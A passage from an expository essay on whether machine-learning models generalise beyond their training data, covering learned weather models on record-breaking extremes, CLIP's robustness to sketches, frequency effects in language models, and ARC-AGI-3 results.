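Distribution shift is probably only part of the explanation. The Michigan team also defined the onset of sepsis differently from Epic, so the two sets of figures don't measure quite the same thing. In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of onset, and begun recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

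## Can learned weather models forecast events beyond the historical record?

The limits of the training data are easier to identify for weather than for photographs or hospital records. Most learned weather models train on the same public archive, so anyone can look up the hottest August afternoon it holds for a given place and check what the models forecast when a hotter one occurs. That often happens soon, because hot records over land now fall several times more often than they would in a stable climate (Van Velthoven, Decancq et al., 2026, *Beyond the record*). Each forecast can also be compared with one from the physics-based models that weather services run, whose equations are the same whether or not conditions break a record.

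### How the two kinds of model work

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid, starts from an estimate of its present state, and solves the equations of motion to predict how that state will change. It uses approximate formulas for processes too small for the grid, such as convection. The usual benchmark is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The studies below use two versions of it, HRES, which is a single high-resolution forecast, and the IFS ensemble, which is a set of 50 forecasts whose spread indicates how uncertain the weather is.

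A learned weather model is a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six or twelve hours ahead from its current state. Feeding the output back in extends the forecast to several days. The training data usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that learned models therefore still depend on physics-based ones, which also supply most of their starting conditions.

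Learned models have done very well on average scores. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) note in their review, *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, that the learned model GraphCast beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 measures. GraphCast is deterministic, so it gives one forecast for each case. Newer learned models are probabilistic and produce an ensemble of forecasts.

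### Training without strong cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed strong tropical cyclones from a learned model's training data to test whether it could still forecast them. They used FourCastNet, an early learned weather model, and ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so for one version of the model the researchers deleted every training sample in which the pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed about a quarter of the data, including nearly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. For a control version, they deleted a random quarter of the data but kept all the strong cyclones. They trained each version five times from different random weights and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with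 pressures below 970 hPa.

One of these was Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds strengthened by 140 km/h in a day. Almost all forecasts from the control version and from a version trained on the full data had the pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. The version trained without strong cyclones at first forecast that Lee would weaken, then strengthened it slowly, with the pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. Results for the other Category 5 storms were similar. When Sun and colleagues started the forecast from a storm already stronger than any in the reduced training data, the model weakened it towards pressures within the range of that data.

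A forecaster would have received a confident prediction of a moderate storm, and the model's ordinary performance would not have revealed the error. The model forecast global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones about as well as the other versions did.

The reduced data did contain pressures below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics, but these did not help. Those storms get their energy from a different process, and their low pressure is a much less reliable sign of high wind. Training on strong cyclones from another ocean helped a good deal. Sun and colleagues trained two more versions, deleting strong cyclones only from the western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic, and tested each version in the ocean whose strong cyclones they had deleted. Both versions forecast that every storm would intensify, and many of the forecasts went well below 970 hPa. In the western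 Pacific, the forecasts matched those of the version trained on the full data for 3 of 13 storms. The remaining gap may be due to the smaller number of strong cyclones left in the training data.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the model failed because its forecast winds and pressures were physically inconsistent. In a real cyclone, above the lowest layer of air, the force from the pressure gradient balances the forces from the Earth's rotation and the wind's curved path. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts broke this balance whether or not the model had trained on strong cyclones. The version trained on strong cyclones still forecast them fairly well, so the missing balance cannot fully explain the failure.

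The experiment covers one fairly old model and one kind of weather, but Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to behave similarly because they learn in much the same way. Messori and colleagues cite a simpler experiment from 2019 in which a network reproduced a small chaotic system almost perfectly but did very poorly on any part of the system left out of its training.

A more recent removal experiment had a different result. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a model that generates artificial rainstorms. Its developers trained it without the 96 storm windows that had the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave the model the initial rainfall of each omitted storm and instructed it to generate an extreme one. Many of the generated storms fell in the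 excluded range. This is an easier test than forecasting, because the instruction specified that the storm should be extreme. The training data may also have contained some storms that were nearly as long and others that were nearly as intense, in which case the model mainly had to combine the two.

### Dubai's rain and the meaning of "unprecedented"

On 16 April 2024, 144 mm of rain fell at Dubai Airport, about as much as it normally gets in a year and a half. Elsewhere in the United Arab Emirates, a station recorded 259.5 mm in 24 hours, reportedly a national record, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. The rainfall was roughly twice the maximum for the region in the training data. Two learned models, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, still forecast it up to eight days ahead.

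*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) attributes the success in Dubai to translocation, in which a model applies what it learned from similar events in other regions. This differs from extrapolation, in which a model learns from weaker events how a stronger one would develop. The paper favors translocation because the global training data contained storms elsewhere with similar dynamics. One storm is weak evidence, but the interpretation fits the cyclone experiment, where training on strong storms from another ocean helped and training on weaker storms from the same ocean did not.

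A weather event that breaks a local record can still be familiar to a model trained on the whole globe. Conversely, as Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, the atmosphere can be in an unfamiliar state without breaking any record. Counting broken local records is a practical way to find unusual cases, but it doesn't distinguish regimes absent from the training distribution from those that are new only to one place.

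### The records of 2018 and 2020

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran the first global test on record-breaking weather. For every land grid cell outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017, and looked for later values beyond those limits. In 2020 alone, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave can account for thousands.

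Three deterministic learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, generally had smaller errors than HRES across all the weather of 2020, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. On record-breaking weather, HRES had the smallest errors at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made), and its advantage was greatest for forecasts a few days ahead. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme the records were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues write that the models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

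The numerical model HRES also made errors. In the preprint of *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) described its error as nearly constant for both heat and cold records, however far the weather exceeded them. In the published version, they claim this only for cold records and report that HRES mildly underestimates heat and wind.

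Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the physical equations in HRES, which still hold when the weather goes beyond the historical range. Sebastian Engelke, one of the team, told Carbon Brief (*Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*) that learned models are "relatively constrained to the range of this dataset". The team expected probabilistic models to have similar trouble because they are trained on the same historical data, and Physics World (2026) reported that the team had begun testing them.

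### How selecting extremes makes a good forecast look bad

Part of this pattern would appear even if the learned models were ideal. Suppose the outcome is $Y=S+N$, where $S$ is a signal the forecaster can know in advance and $N$ is unpredictable noise. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A deterministic model trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast the mean of the possible outcomes, which here is $S$. On average over all cases, this forecast is neither too high nor too low.

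Now keep only the cases in which the outcome was 4. Some of them had a strong signal and some had lucky noise. Because the two have equal variance, each contributes half on average:

$$E[S\mid Y=4]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)+\mathrm{Var}(N)}\times 4=2.$$

An ideal forecast can average 2 when the outcome is 4, and 3 when the outcome is 6, so that its shortfall grows in proportion to the outcome. This can happen even though nothing caps the forecast and the outcome averages 4 whenever the forecast is 4. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove a more general version. For a given state of knowledge, an ideal forecast of the mean is too low on average for outcomes above any threshold, and raising the threshold never reduces the bias. A growing underestimate is therefore not by itself evidence that a model can't extrapolate.

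Selecting cases by their outcome also favors exaggerated forecasts, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose a second forecaster doubles every forecast to $2S$. When the outcome is 4, her typical (root mean square) error is 1.41, compared with 2.12 for the ideal forecast. Over all cases, her error is still 1.41, but the ideal forecast's error is only 1.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that this kind of effect explains much of HRES's advantage. A deterministic learned model estimates an average of possible futures, which smooths out extremes, whereas HRES calculates one possible future. For the heat records of 2022, HRES's forecast was hotter than the IFS ensemble mean more than 80% of the time.

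The argument shows that the comparison was unequal, but I think it explains less than Wessel and colleagues suggest.

A third forecaster might issue one realistic future, $S+N'$, where $N'$ is fresh random noise with variance 1. When the outcome is 4, this forecast also averages 2, but its typical error is 2.35, compared with 2.12 for the ideal mean. A forecast therefore doesn't beat the ideal mean on record events just because it is a single realistic run. HRES may have had better information about those cases, exaggerated somewhat, or benefited from the data used to score it, or the learned models may have fallen short of the ideal mean.

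To avoid this dilemma, Zhang and colleagues selected the cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast adapted for operational use had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had smaller errors. The researchers also compared how many actual records each model forecast at a given rate of false alarms, and HRES again did better.

### Ensembles and the records of 2022

A probabilistic forecast can give a record a 10% chance even if its average stays well below the record. The Brier score measures the squared difference between that probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. To judge severity as well, Van Velthoven and colleagues use a score that compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome, but only beyond a threshold $u$:

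$$\int_u^\infty \big[F(z)-\mathbf 1\{x\le z\}\big]^2\,dz,$$

where $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of a value no higher than $z$, $x$ is the outcome, and the indicator $\mathbf 1\{x\le z\}$ is 1 if $x\le z$ and 0 otherwise. They average it over all cases, including those without a record, so false alarms count against a model as well as misses.

One study compared four learned ensembles (ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini) with the IFS ensemble on the land weather of 2022, using the extremes of 1979 to 2021 as the records to beat. Two days ahead, all four scored better than the IFS ensemble, by 18% to 34% on heat records and by 34% to 41% on cold records. Ten days ahead, the advantage shrank to between 2% and 10% for heat and between 9% and 17% for cold. The study also tested more extreme events by raising the threshold beyond the old record, based on how much each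 month's extreme varies from year to year. At two standard deviations beyond the record, the two-day advantage for heat rose to between 55% and 62%.

Wind was harder to forecast. Two days ahead, three of the models beat the IFS ensemble by 16% to 19% for winds at the record, but GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, was 29% worse. Ten days ahead, for winds two standard deviations beyond the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were both about 5% worse than the IFS ensemble. Only ArchesWeatherGen beat the ensemble at every lead time, both at the record and at every distance beyond it.

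The large figure for deep heat records should be read cautiously, because only 28 cases in the whole year went that far beyond the record, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. The IFS ensemble also forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5, so a model could score much better by raising fewer false alarms. WeatherNext 2 scored 61% better than the IFS ensemble over all cases, but its forecast distributions were 18% worse on the 28 actual events. That last comparison selects cases by outcome, so it has the bias described above. The evidence for cold is more direct, because all four models did better on the deep cold records that occurred.

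Wessel and colleagues focused on heat in the same year, using a much finer grid. In forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the IFS ensemble's Brier score for records by 24%, and WeatherGen, the operational version of the learned model GenCast, improved on it by 21%. Statistically correcting the IFS ensemble for its past errors, as weather services commonly do, improved its score by only 14%. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the uncorrected IFS ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the learned models.

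On 19 July 2022, the temperature in London was higher than every ensemble forecast made 36 and 12 hours ahead by the IFS, a physics-based weather model, but the learned models assigned substantial probability to temperatures close to the one observed.

The two studies support each other on heat, but neither shows that the learned models extrapolated. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits beyond the training distribution. They also defined records relative to 1979 to 2017, while WeatherNext 2 was trained on data through 2021 for its 2022 forecasts, according to Van Velthoven and colleagues. Some of the "record" heat may therefore have had a precedent in that model's training data from 2018 to 2021.

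### Which data count as the truth

Nobody measures the temperature in every grid cell, so researchers score forecasts against a reconstruction, such as ERA5 or the HRES analysis. The HRES analysis, also called HRES-fc0, is the state from which each HRES forecast starts. Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and mainly scored the learned models against ERA5, and HRES against its own analysis.

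Van Velthoven and colleagues reexamined the deterministic forecasts for 2020 on a coarser grid and scored every model against both. The table gives typical errors for two-day forecasts on the same set of records, which they identified using ERA5.

| Records | HRES, scored on ERA5 | GraphCast, scored on ERA5 | HRES, scored on HRES analysis | GraphCast, scored on HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
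| Heat (°C) | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Cold (°C) | 2.51 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Wind (m/s) | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

For temperature, each model is more accurate on the data from its own system. This weakens the claim that HRES is better on heat and cold records, though it doesn't establish the opposite. For wind, HRES is more accurate on both datasets, so its advantage is harder to dismiss, but it still depends on how cases are selected. Among wind records that both HRES and a learned model had forecast, the learned model had the smaller error on ERA5.

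The reconstructions also differ in which records they contain. On the fine grid used by Wessel and colleagues, ERA5 has 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the HRES analysis has 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The HRES analysis has a finer resolution and shows more detail in mountains and along coasts. Wessel and colleagues used it for their main results, and the developers of the operational learned models had also fine-tuned them on it. When evaluated against ERA5, those models lost much of their advantage, and the IFS ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some hours of the day. An older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, beat the IFS ensemble on ERA5 but did worst on the HRES analysis.

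To get closer to direct measurements, Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against data from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for station records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%. This is probably the best evidence for the learned models on heat, although both reconstructions also use the station data. All the forecasts look worse against the stations, however. About half of the station records were above every member of the learned ensembles, compared with just over 60% for the IFS ensemble.

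Another way to make the comparison fairer is to recalibrate every deterministic model with the same statistical method and measure how much useful information its forecasts contain. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) did this and found GraphCast and FuXi the most informative in most settings, even at record-breaking thresholds. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found similar amounts of information in all the models' forecasts and traced most of the differences in ranking to calibration. HRES forecasts records much more often than the other models, so it does well on scores that mainly penalize misses and worse on scores that penalize false alarms. Van Velthoven and colleagues caution that such recalibration is fitted to the same cases used for scoring, so a forecaster might not achieve the same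 gains on future records.

### The review and the open disputes

In November 2026, Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers that compare learned and physics-based models on extreme weather. They conclude that learned models mostly do better on temperature extremes within the range of the training data and on the paths of tropical cyclones, while physics-based models tend to be better at intensity. They also find that physics-based models still do better on record-breaking events.

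That last verdict rests on limited evidence, because only a handful of the 73 papers deal with record-breaking events, and only the one by Zhang and colleagues tests models on them systematically and globally. The search excluded preprints, so it missed the October replies. Messori and colleagues mention that unpublished work has produced contrasting results, and say that the published literature largely lacks independent tests of learned ensembles on record-breaking events.

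The case studies in the review show mixed results. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the American High Plains and temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, learned models predicted the front's arrival better than physics-based models, which moved it too slowly, but the learned models did not reproduce the sharp temperature drop. The researchers who studied the front suspected that the learned models had given it the typical speed of past fronts. For the extreme rainfall in Henan, China, in July 2021, GraphCast predicted the location of the rain better than HRES but underestimated the total by more.

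Combining learned and physics-based models often works better than using either alone. During floods in northern China in July 2023, researchers fed large-scale forecasts from Pangu-Weather into a regional physics-based model. This extended the lead time for useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain from 3 days to 8.5 days.

For heat, researchers now mostly dispute how to score forecasts and which data to trust, and comparisons with weather station data favour the learned ensembles. How well the models forecast winds far above previous records remains unsettled, and heavy rain and cyclones are harder still to assess because few extreme cases exist. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones and found that the two operational ones improved on the IFS ensemble more near cyclones than they did worldwide. This result doesn't show whether the models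 could have forecast the cyclones without similar storms in their training data. Wessel and colleagues recommend more experiments like the one on FourCastNet, in which researchers removed extreme events from the training data and retrained the model.

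## Does training on much broader data remove the problem?

FourCastNet forecast strong cyclones badly after researchers removed them from its training data, so an obvious remedy is to leave nothing out. Developers of foundation models collect text and images from much of the public web so that few inputs will be of an unfamiliar kind. If the training data covered nearly everything, a model's behavior outside it would hardly matter.

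### Is dense sampling enough?

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein argued for something like this in *Direct Fit to Nature* (2020), a paper on brains and artificial networks. They contrast models that capture a process in a simple rule, such as a law of physics, with models that have very many parameters and fit a huge number of examples directly. They accept that a directly fitted model fails beyond its examples, but argue that if the examples are dense and varied enough, nearly every new case lies close to earlier ones and interpolation is enough.

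The number of examples needed depends on how many independent ways the cases can vary. Suppose there are $d$ of them, each running from 0 to 1, and a new case should match an earlier one to within about a tenth in every respect. Dividing each range into ten parts gives $10^d$ cells to fill. Bonnasse-Gahot's small image networks kept their accuracy in compressed spaces with 8 dimensions. With $d=8$ there are 100 million cells, and companies have trained on more images than that. With $d=16$ there are ten thousand trillion, and no plausible collection is large enough unless the model can use some structure that lets it skip most of the cells.

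Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalize only within the space covered by their training data. In his best-known example, from 1998, a network learns to copy binary numbers but is trained only on even ones, which end in 0. Given an odd number, it copies the other digits but tends to output 0 for the last. People who see the same examples usually assume that copying applies to every digit. Marcus concluded that a system needs operations on variables ("copy whatever is there") to go beyond its examples. In 2025 he repeated the argument for large language models. In his view, more data enlarges the space in which a network can generalize, but the network still can't generalize beyond it.

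François Chollet, who designed the ARC series of reasoning tests, views training as fitting a curve to data. In his view, the curve is reliable only near the data, so a new task requires a system that can build a new solution on the spot. His current position appears in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper on the latest test in the series. According to the paper, base language models, which answer without a long chain of intermediate reasoning, can only retrieve and interpolate patterns from their training data. Reasoning models can adapt to tasks further from that data, but only in fields where the base model has enough knowledge and exact feedback shows whether an answer is correct.

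All of these researchers expect a directly fitted model to fail on cases far from its training examples. They disagree about how many of the cases that matter are that far away, and about whether training can produce anything other than a fitted curve.

### Why CLIP coped with shifts that defeated earlier models

The best-studied case of broad training is CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021. It learned by matching 400 million images from the web with their captions. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Most earlier models lost about 12 points of accuracy on the second ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues built, but CLIP models lost only about 6. They also did far better on sketches and on objects in odd positions.

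Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause. More accurate models usually do better under shift as well, so they measured how far a model lies above the usual line:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big).$$

Here $\beta$ predicts accuracy on the new test set from accuracy on the old one, based on models trained only on ImageNet. The quantity $\rho$ is called effective robustness.

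CLIP differed from earlier models in five ways that might have explained its robustness: the number of images, the choice of images, the captions, the phrases used for classification, and the contrastive loss, which rewards correct matches between images and captions. Earlier studies had already ruled out the number of images, because training on a random subset of a data set lowers accuracy but leaves the model on the same line relating accuracy on the original test set to accuracy on shifted data.

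To test the captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the photographs with this text, as CLIP is trained, and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. The two models had roughly the same effective robustness, far below that of the original CLIP. They then trained a model without any language component on about 15 million web photographs that were known to produce high robustness when used to train CLIP. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same photographs, and its effective robustness was similar. Changing the phrases increased robustness only by making the model less accurate, and other contrastive methods trained on ImageNet showed little or no gain.

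The remaining explanation is the choice of images. Fang and colleagues credit the images' greater diversity, which could help either because varied photographs teach a network features that also work for sketches, or simply because the web collection contains a lot of sketches.

### Removing the sketches

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, first searched for near-copies of test images in LAION, a public web collection that developers use to train open versions of CLIP. LAION contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches, while the ImageNet training set contained near-duplicates of 0.04%. CLIP was also more accurate on sketches that were more similar to images in LAION. It classified 35% of the sketches correctly when they had no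 close counterpart in LAION, and up to 69% when LAION contained a duplicate.

For each test sketch, the team then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to it than any ImageNet photograph was. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million training images. A new CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to score about 14%. Near-copies of the test images therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

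But the deletion left millions of other sketches in place. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, the model could still learn from sketches of cats. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), an overlapping team estimated that at least 11 million "renditions" (sketches, paintings, clip art and similar images) remained in one of the reduced collections. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained classifiers to separate renditions from photographs, and used the classifiers to build a training set of 57 million photographs. They also removed images of the wrong type from the test sets. The table gives the accuracy of CLIP models trained on equal numbers of images.

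| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Removing the renditions from the training data more than halved accuracy on renditions, although they made up only about 8% to 14% of the random selection. Accuracy on photographs did not fall, so a developer who tested the model only on photographs would have missed the loss. Training on more photographs raised accuracy but did not make them a better substitute for sketches, since the relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million.

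The photographs were still useful. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above guessing, and models that had seen more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. (The 17.8% may be slightly too high, because the filter was imperfect. On held-out LAION images, about 5% of those it accepted as photographs were something else.)

The two experiments are consistent with each other. CLIP's training data must include sketches, but it does not seem to need sketches much like those in the test. CLIP may combine what it learned about dogs from photographs with what it learned about sketching from other sketches, a possibility the 2023 paper mentions as an open question. That would go beyond matching test images to similar training images, but it would still fail if the training data contained no sketches.

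### Frequent tasks and frequent answers

Web text is harder to sort into distinct kinds than images, which can be divided into photographs and sketches, so researchers often look at how accuracy changes with how common a text or task is. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested language models on tasks that have one correct answer, however common that answer is. One task was to decode a message in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places through the alphabet. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the decoded message was a likely sequence of words, and 13% when it was an unlikely one. The models also did better on common versions of a task than on equally difficult rare ones. For example, shifting letters by 13 places is a popular way to hide spoilers on the web, while most other shifts are uncommon.

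A model that does better when the correct answer is common may have only memorised common answers, but it may also be using an unreliable procedure. Suppose it decodes a message imperfectly, and its working favours the correct sentence over a similar wrong one by four to one. If the wrong sentence is ten times as common in ordinary text, and the model takes that into account as a good guesser would, it gives the correct sentence odds of 4 to 10 and picks it only 29% of the time. If its working were free of errors, the frequency of the sentence would have no effect.

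McCoy and colleagues repeated some of the tests in 2024 with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate on likely material and used fewer intermediate steps there.

### Chains of reasoning in a world of two operations

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested whether written reasoning steps, known as chain of thought, let a model go beyond its training distribution. They used artificial data so they would know exactly what that distribution contained. The "texts" are strings of two to six letters, and there are two main operations. One moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and write down the intermediate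 result.

The models got 100% of the full answers right, including the steps, on combinations that had appeared in training. After training on letter-shift twice, letter-shift then rotation, and rotation then letter-shift, they got 0.01% right when they had to apply the rotation twice, which was a new combination of the same operations. Their intermediate steps were correct, but their final answers were wrong. In another test, models trained on one order of the two operations and tested on the other gave correct answers with the wrong steps, because the result is the same in either order. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters until their output had four.

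The models scored 0.00% when the test used an operation that had never appeared in training. No method could have succeeded, because a model trained from scratch has no way to know what an unfamiliar operation does. The models' failure on a new combination of known operations is more informative, although they had only three combinations from which to learn that operations can be combined freely. They quickly learned the new combination in further training, when it made up only about 0.015% of the data.

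Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem. If no single loss exceeds $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{\text{test}}\;\le\;\hat R_{\text{train}}+2B\,\Delta+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on $n$ training cases and $\Delta$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of cases. For combinations that never occur in training, $\Delta=1$. The right side is then at least $2B$, which is no limit at all, since the loss can't exceed $B$ anyway. The theorem allows the models to fail but does not predict it. A model that had learned the general rule would satisfy the inequality just as well.

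Small models trained on only two operations may also be a poor guide to systems trained on much of the web, which contains many examples of people combining familiar steps in new ways. Zhao and colleagues partly address this concern. The models they trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters and behaved similarly at every size. They also fine-tuned two pretrained language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the artificial tasks and saw similar trends. But fine-tuning on a narrow set of cases can itself teach a model to handle only those cases. It also doesn't test whether a broadly trained model could follow a new procedure if someone explained it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the companies that build commercial models can measure how far a question lies from those models' training data.

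### Tasks built to be new

The ARC tests' designers can't control what the models have seen, so they try to write tasks that nobody has seen. In the first version, from 2019, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Base language models did poorly, and according to *ARC-AGI-3* the latest ones still do. But reasoning models made rapid progress on the first two versions from late 2024.

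The foundation now thinks dense sampling contributed to that progress. To sample densely, a developer can have a model generate more tasks of the same type, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this until millions of tasks cover the area. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. These are the colours used in ARC tasks, but neither the colour code nor the test appeared in the prompt. This strongly suggests that the training data contained many ARC tasks, but not that anyone set out to beat the test.

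ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player receives no instructions and has to find out by acting what the controls do and how to win. The designers rejected games that were too similar. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. Simulated players that acted at random for a million steps had to fail every level after the introductory one. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people who are also new to the game.

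People can solve all the games. At the test's release in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It got that score with the Standard harness, software that connects all models to the games on the same terms and keeps only the notes a model chooses to save. It scored up to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories.

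| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Unsolved mathematical problems, of which Paul Erdős left hundreds, also provide tasks whose answers are absent from the training data. A correct proof of a problem that was really open can't be a copy, but lists of open problems sometimes include one already solved in an obscure paper. The proof may also use only familiar techniques, so a success shows that the model has combined known methods in a new way, but not necessarily that it has gone beyond them.

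### Coverage, learned procedures or search

Wider coverage could explain much of the rise on ARC-AGI-3. Some of the games are public, and a preview of the test appeared in July 2025, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), so developers had more than a year before Astra's result to generate games in the same style. The hidden games differ from the public ones, but the same studio made both from the same short list of basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and agents. The foundation excludes pairs of games that share most of their solution, but it cannot exclude games that resemble those in a company's private collection.

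Coverage can't be the whole explanation, however. At maximum effort, the same model with the same training data scored 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with the other. The harnesses differed in how much of its own earlier work the model could use.

A second candidate is search at the time of answering, in which a system tries out possible solutions, checks them and improves them. The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, scored about 20% with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations and no broad training. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* finds that the best systems in the 2025 competition repeatedly proposed solutions and tested them against feedback. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' report, adds that networks with only 7 million parameters and no pretraining had become competitive by adjusting their weights in this way. For grid puzzles, then,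 search can replace much of the coverage from training data.

It is less clear how much search contributed to Astra's result. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 35.2% without extra reasoning to 62.7% at the maximum, with a dip at the low setting. With the Provider Adapter harness, it hardly changed, so the model didn't need to deliberate at length before each move when it had a good memory of the game. Even without deliberation, though, the model still acts, observes and adjusts over many turns, which is a kind of search. Blind trial and error is unlikely, because at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter harness Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more. But its count excludes anything the model tries in its own reasoning, so Astra may still have searched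 a great deal internally.

Astra's notes suggest that it uses learned procedures. For each game it invented a compact notation for the positions of objects, the effects of the controls and the planned order of moves. In another set-up, where it could run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and used another script to compare its predictions with what happened. Astra built these tools separately for each game, but the practice of modelling a game and testing the model carries over from one game to the next. In comments on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation also stresses how efficiently Astra learns new environments.

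The procedures could still have come from broad data. The web has many examples of people describing a system in symbols, writing a program for it and correcting the program when it fails. Modelling a game in code can therefore be familiar from training even when the game is new. In the sine experiment, the researchers had to supply the useful representation, but here training may have supplied it. Learned tendencies can also mislead, as TimesFM's tendency to continue waves did on the polynomial. An agent in a game has an advantage over TimesFM because it can find out that its assumption is wrong.

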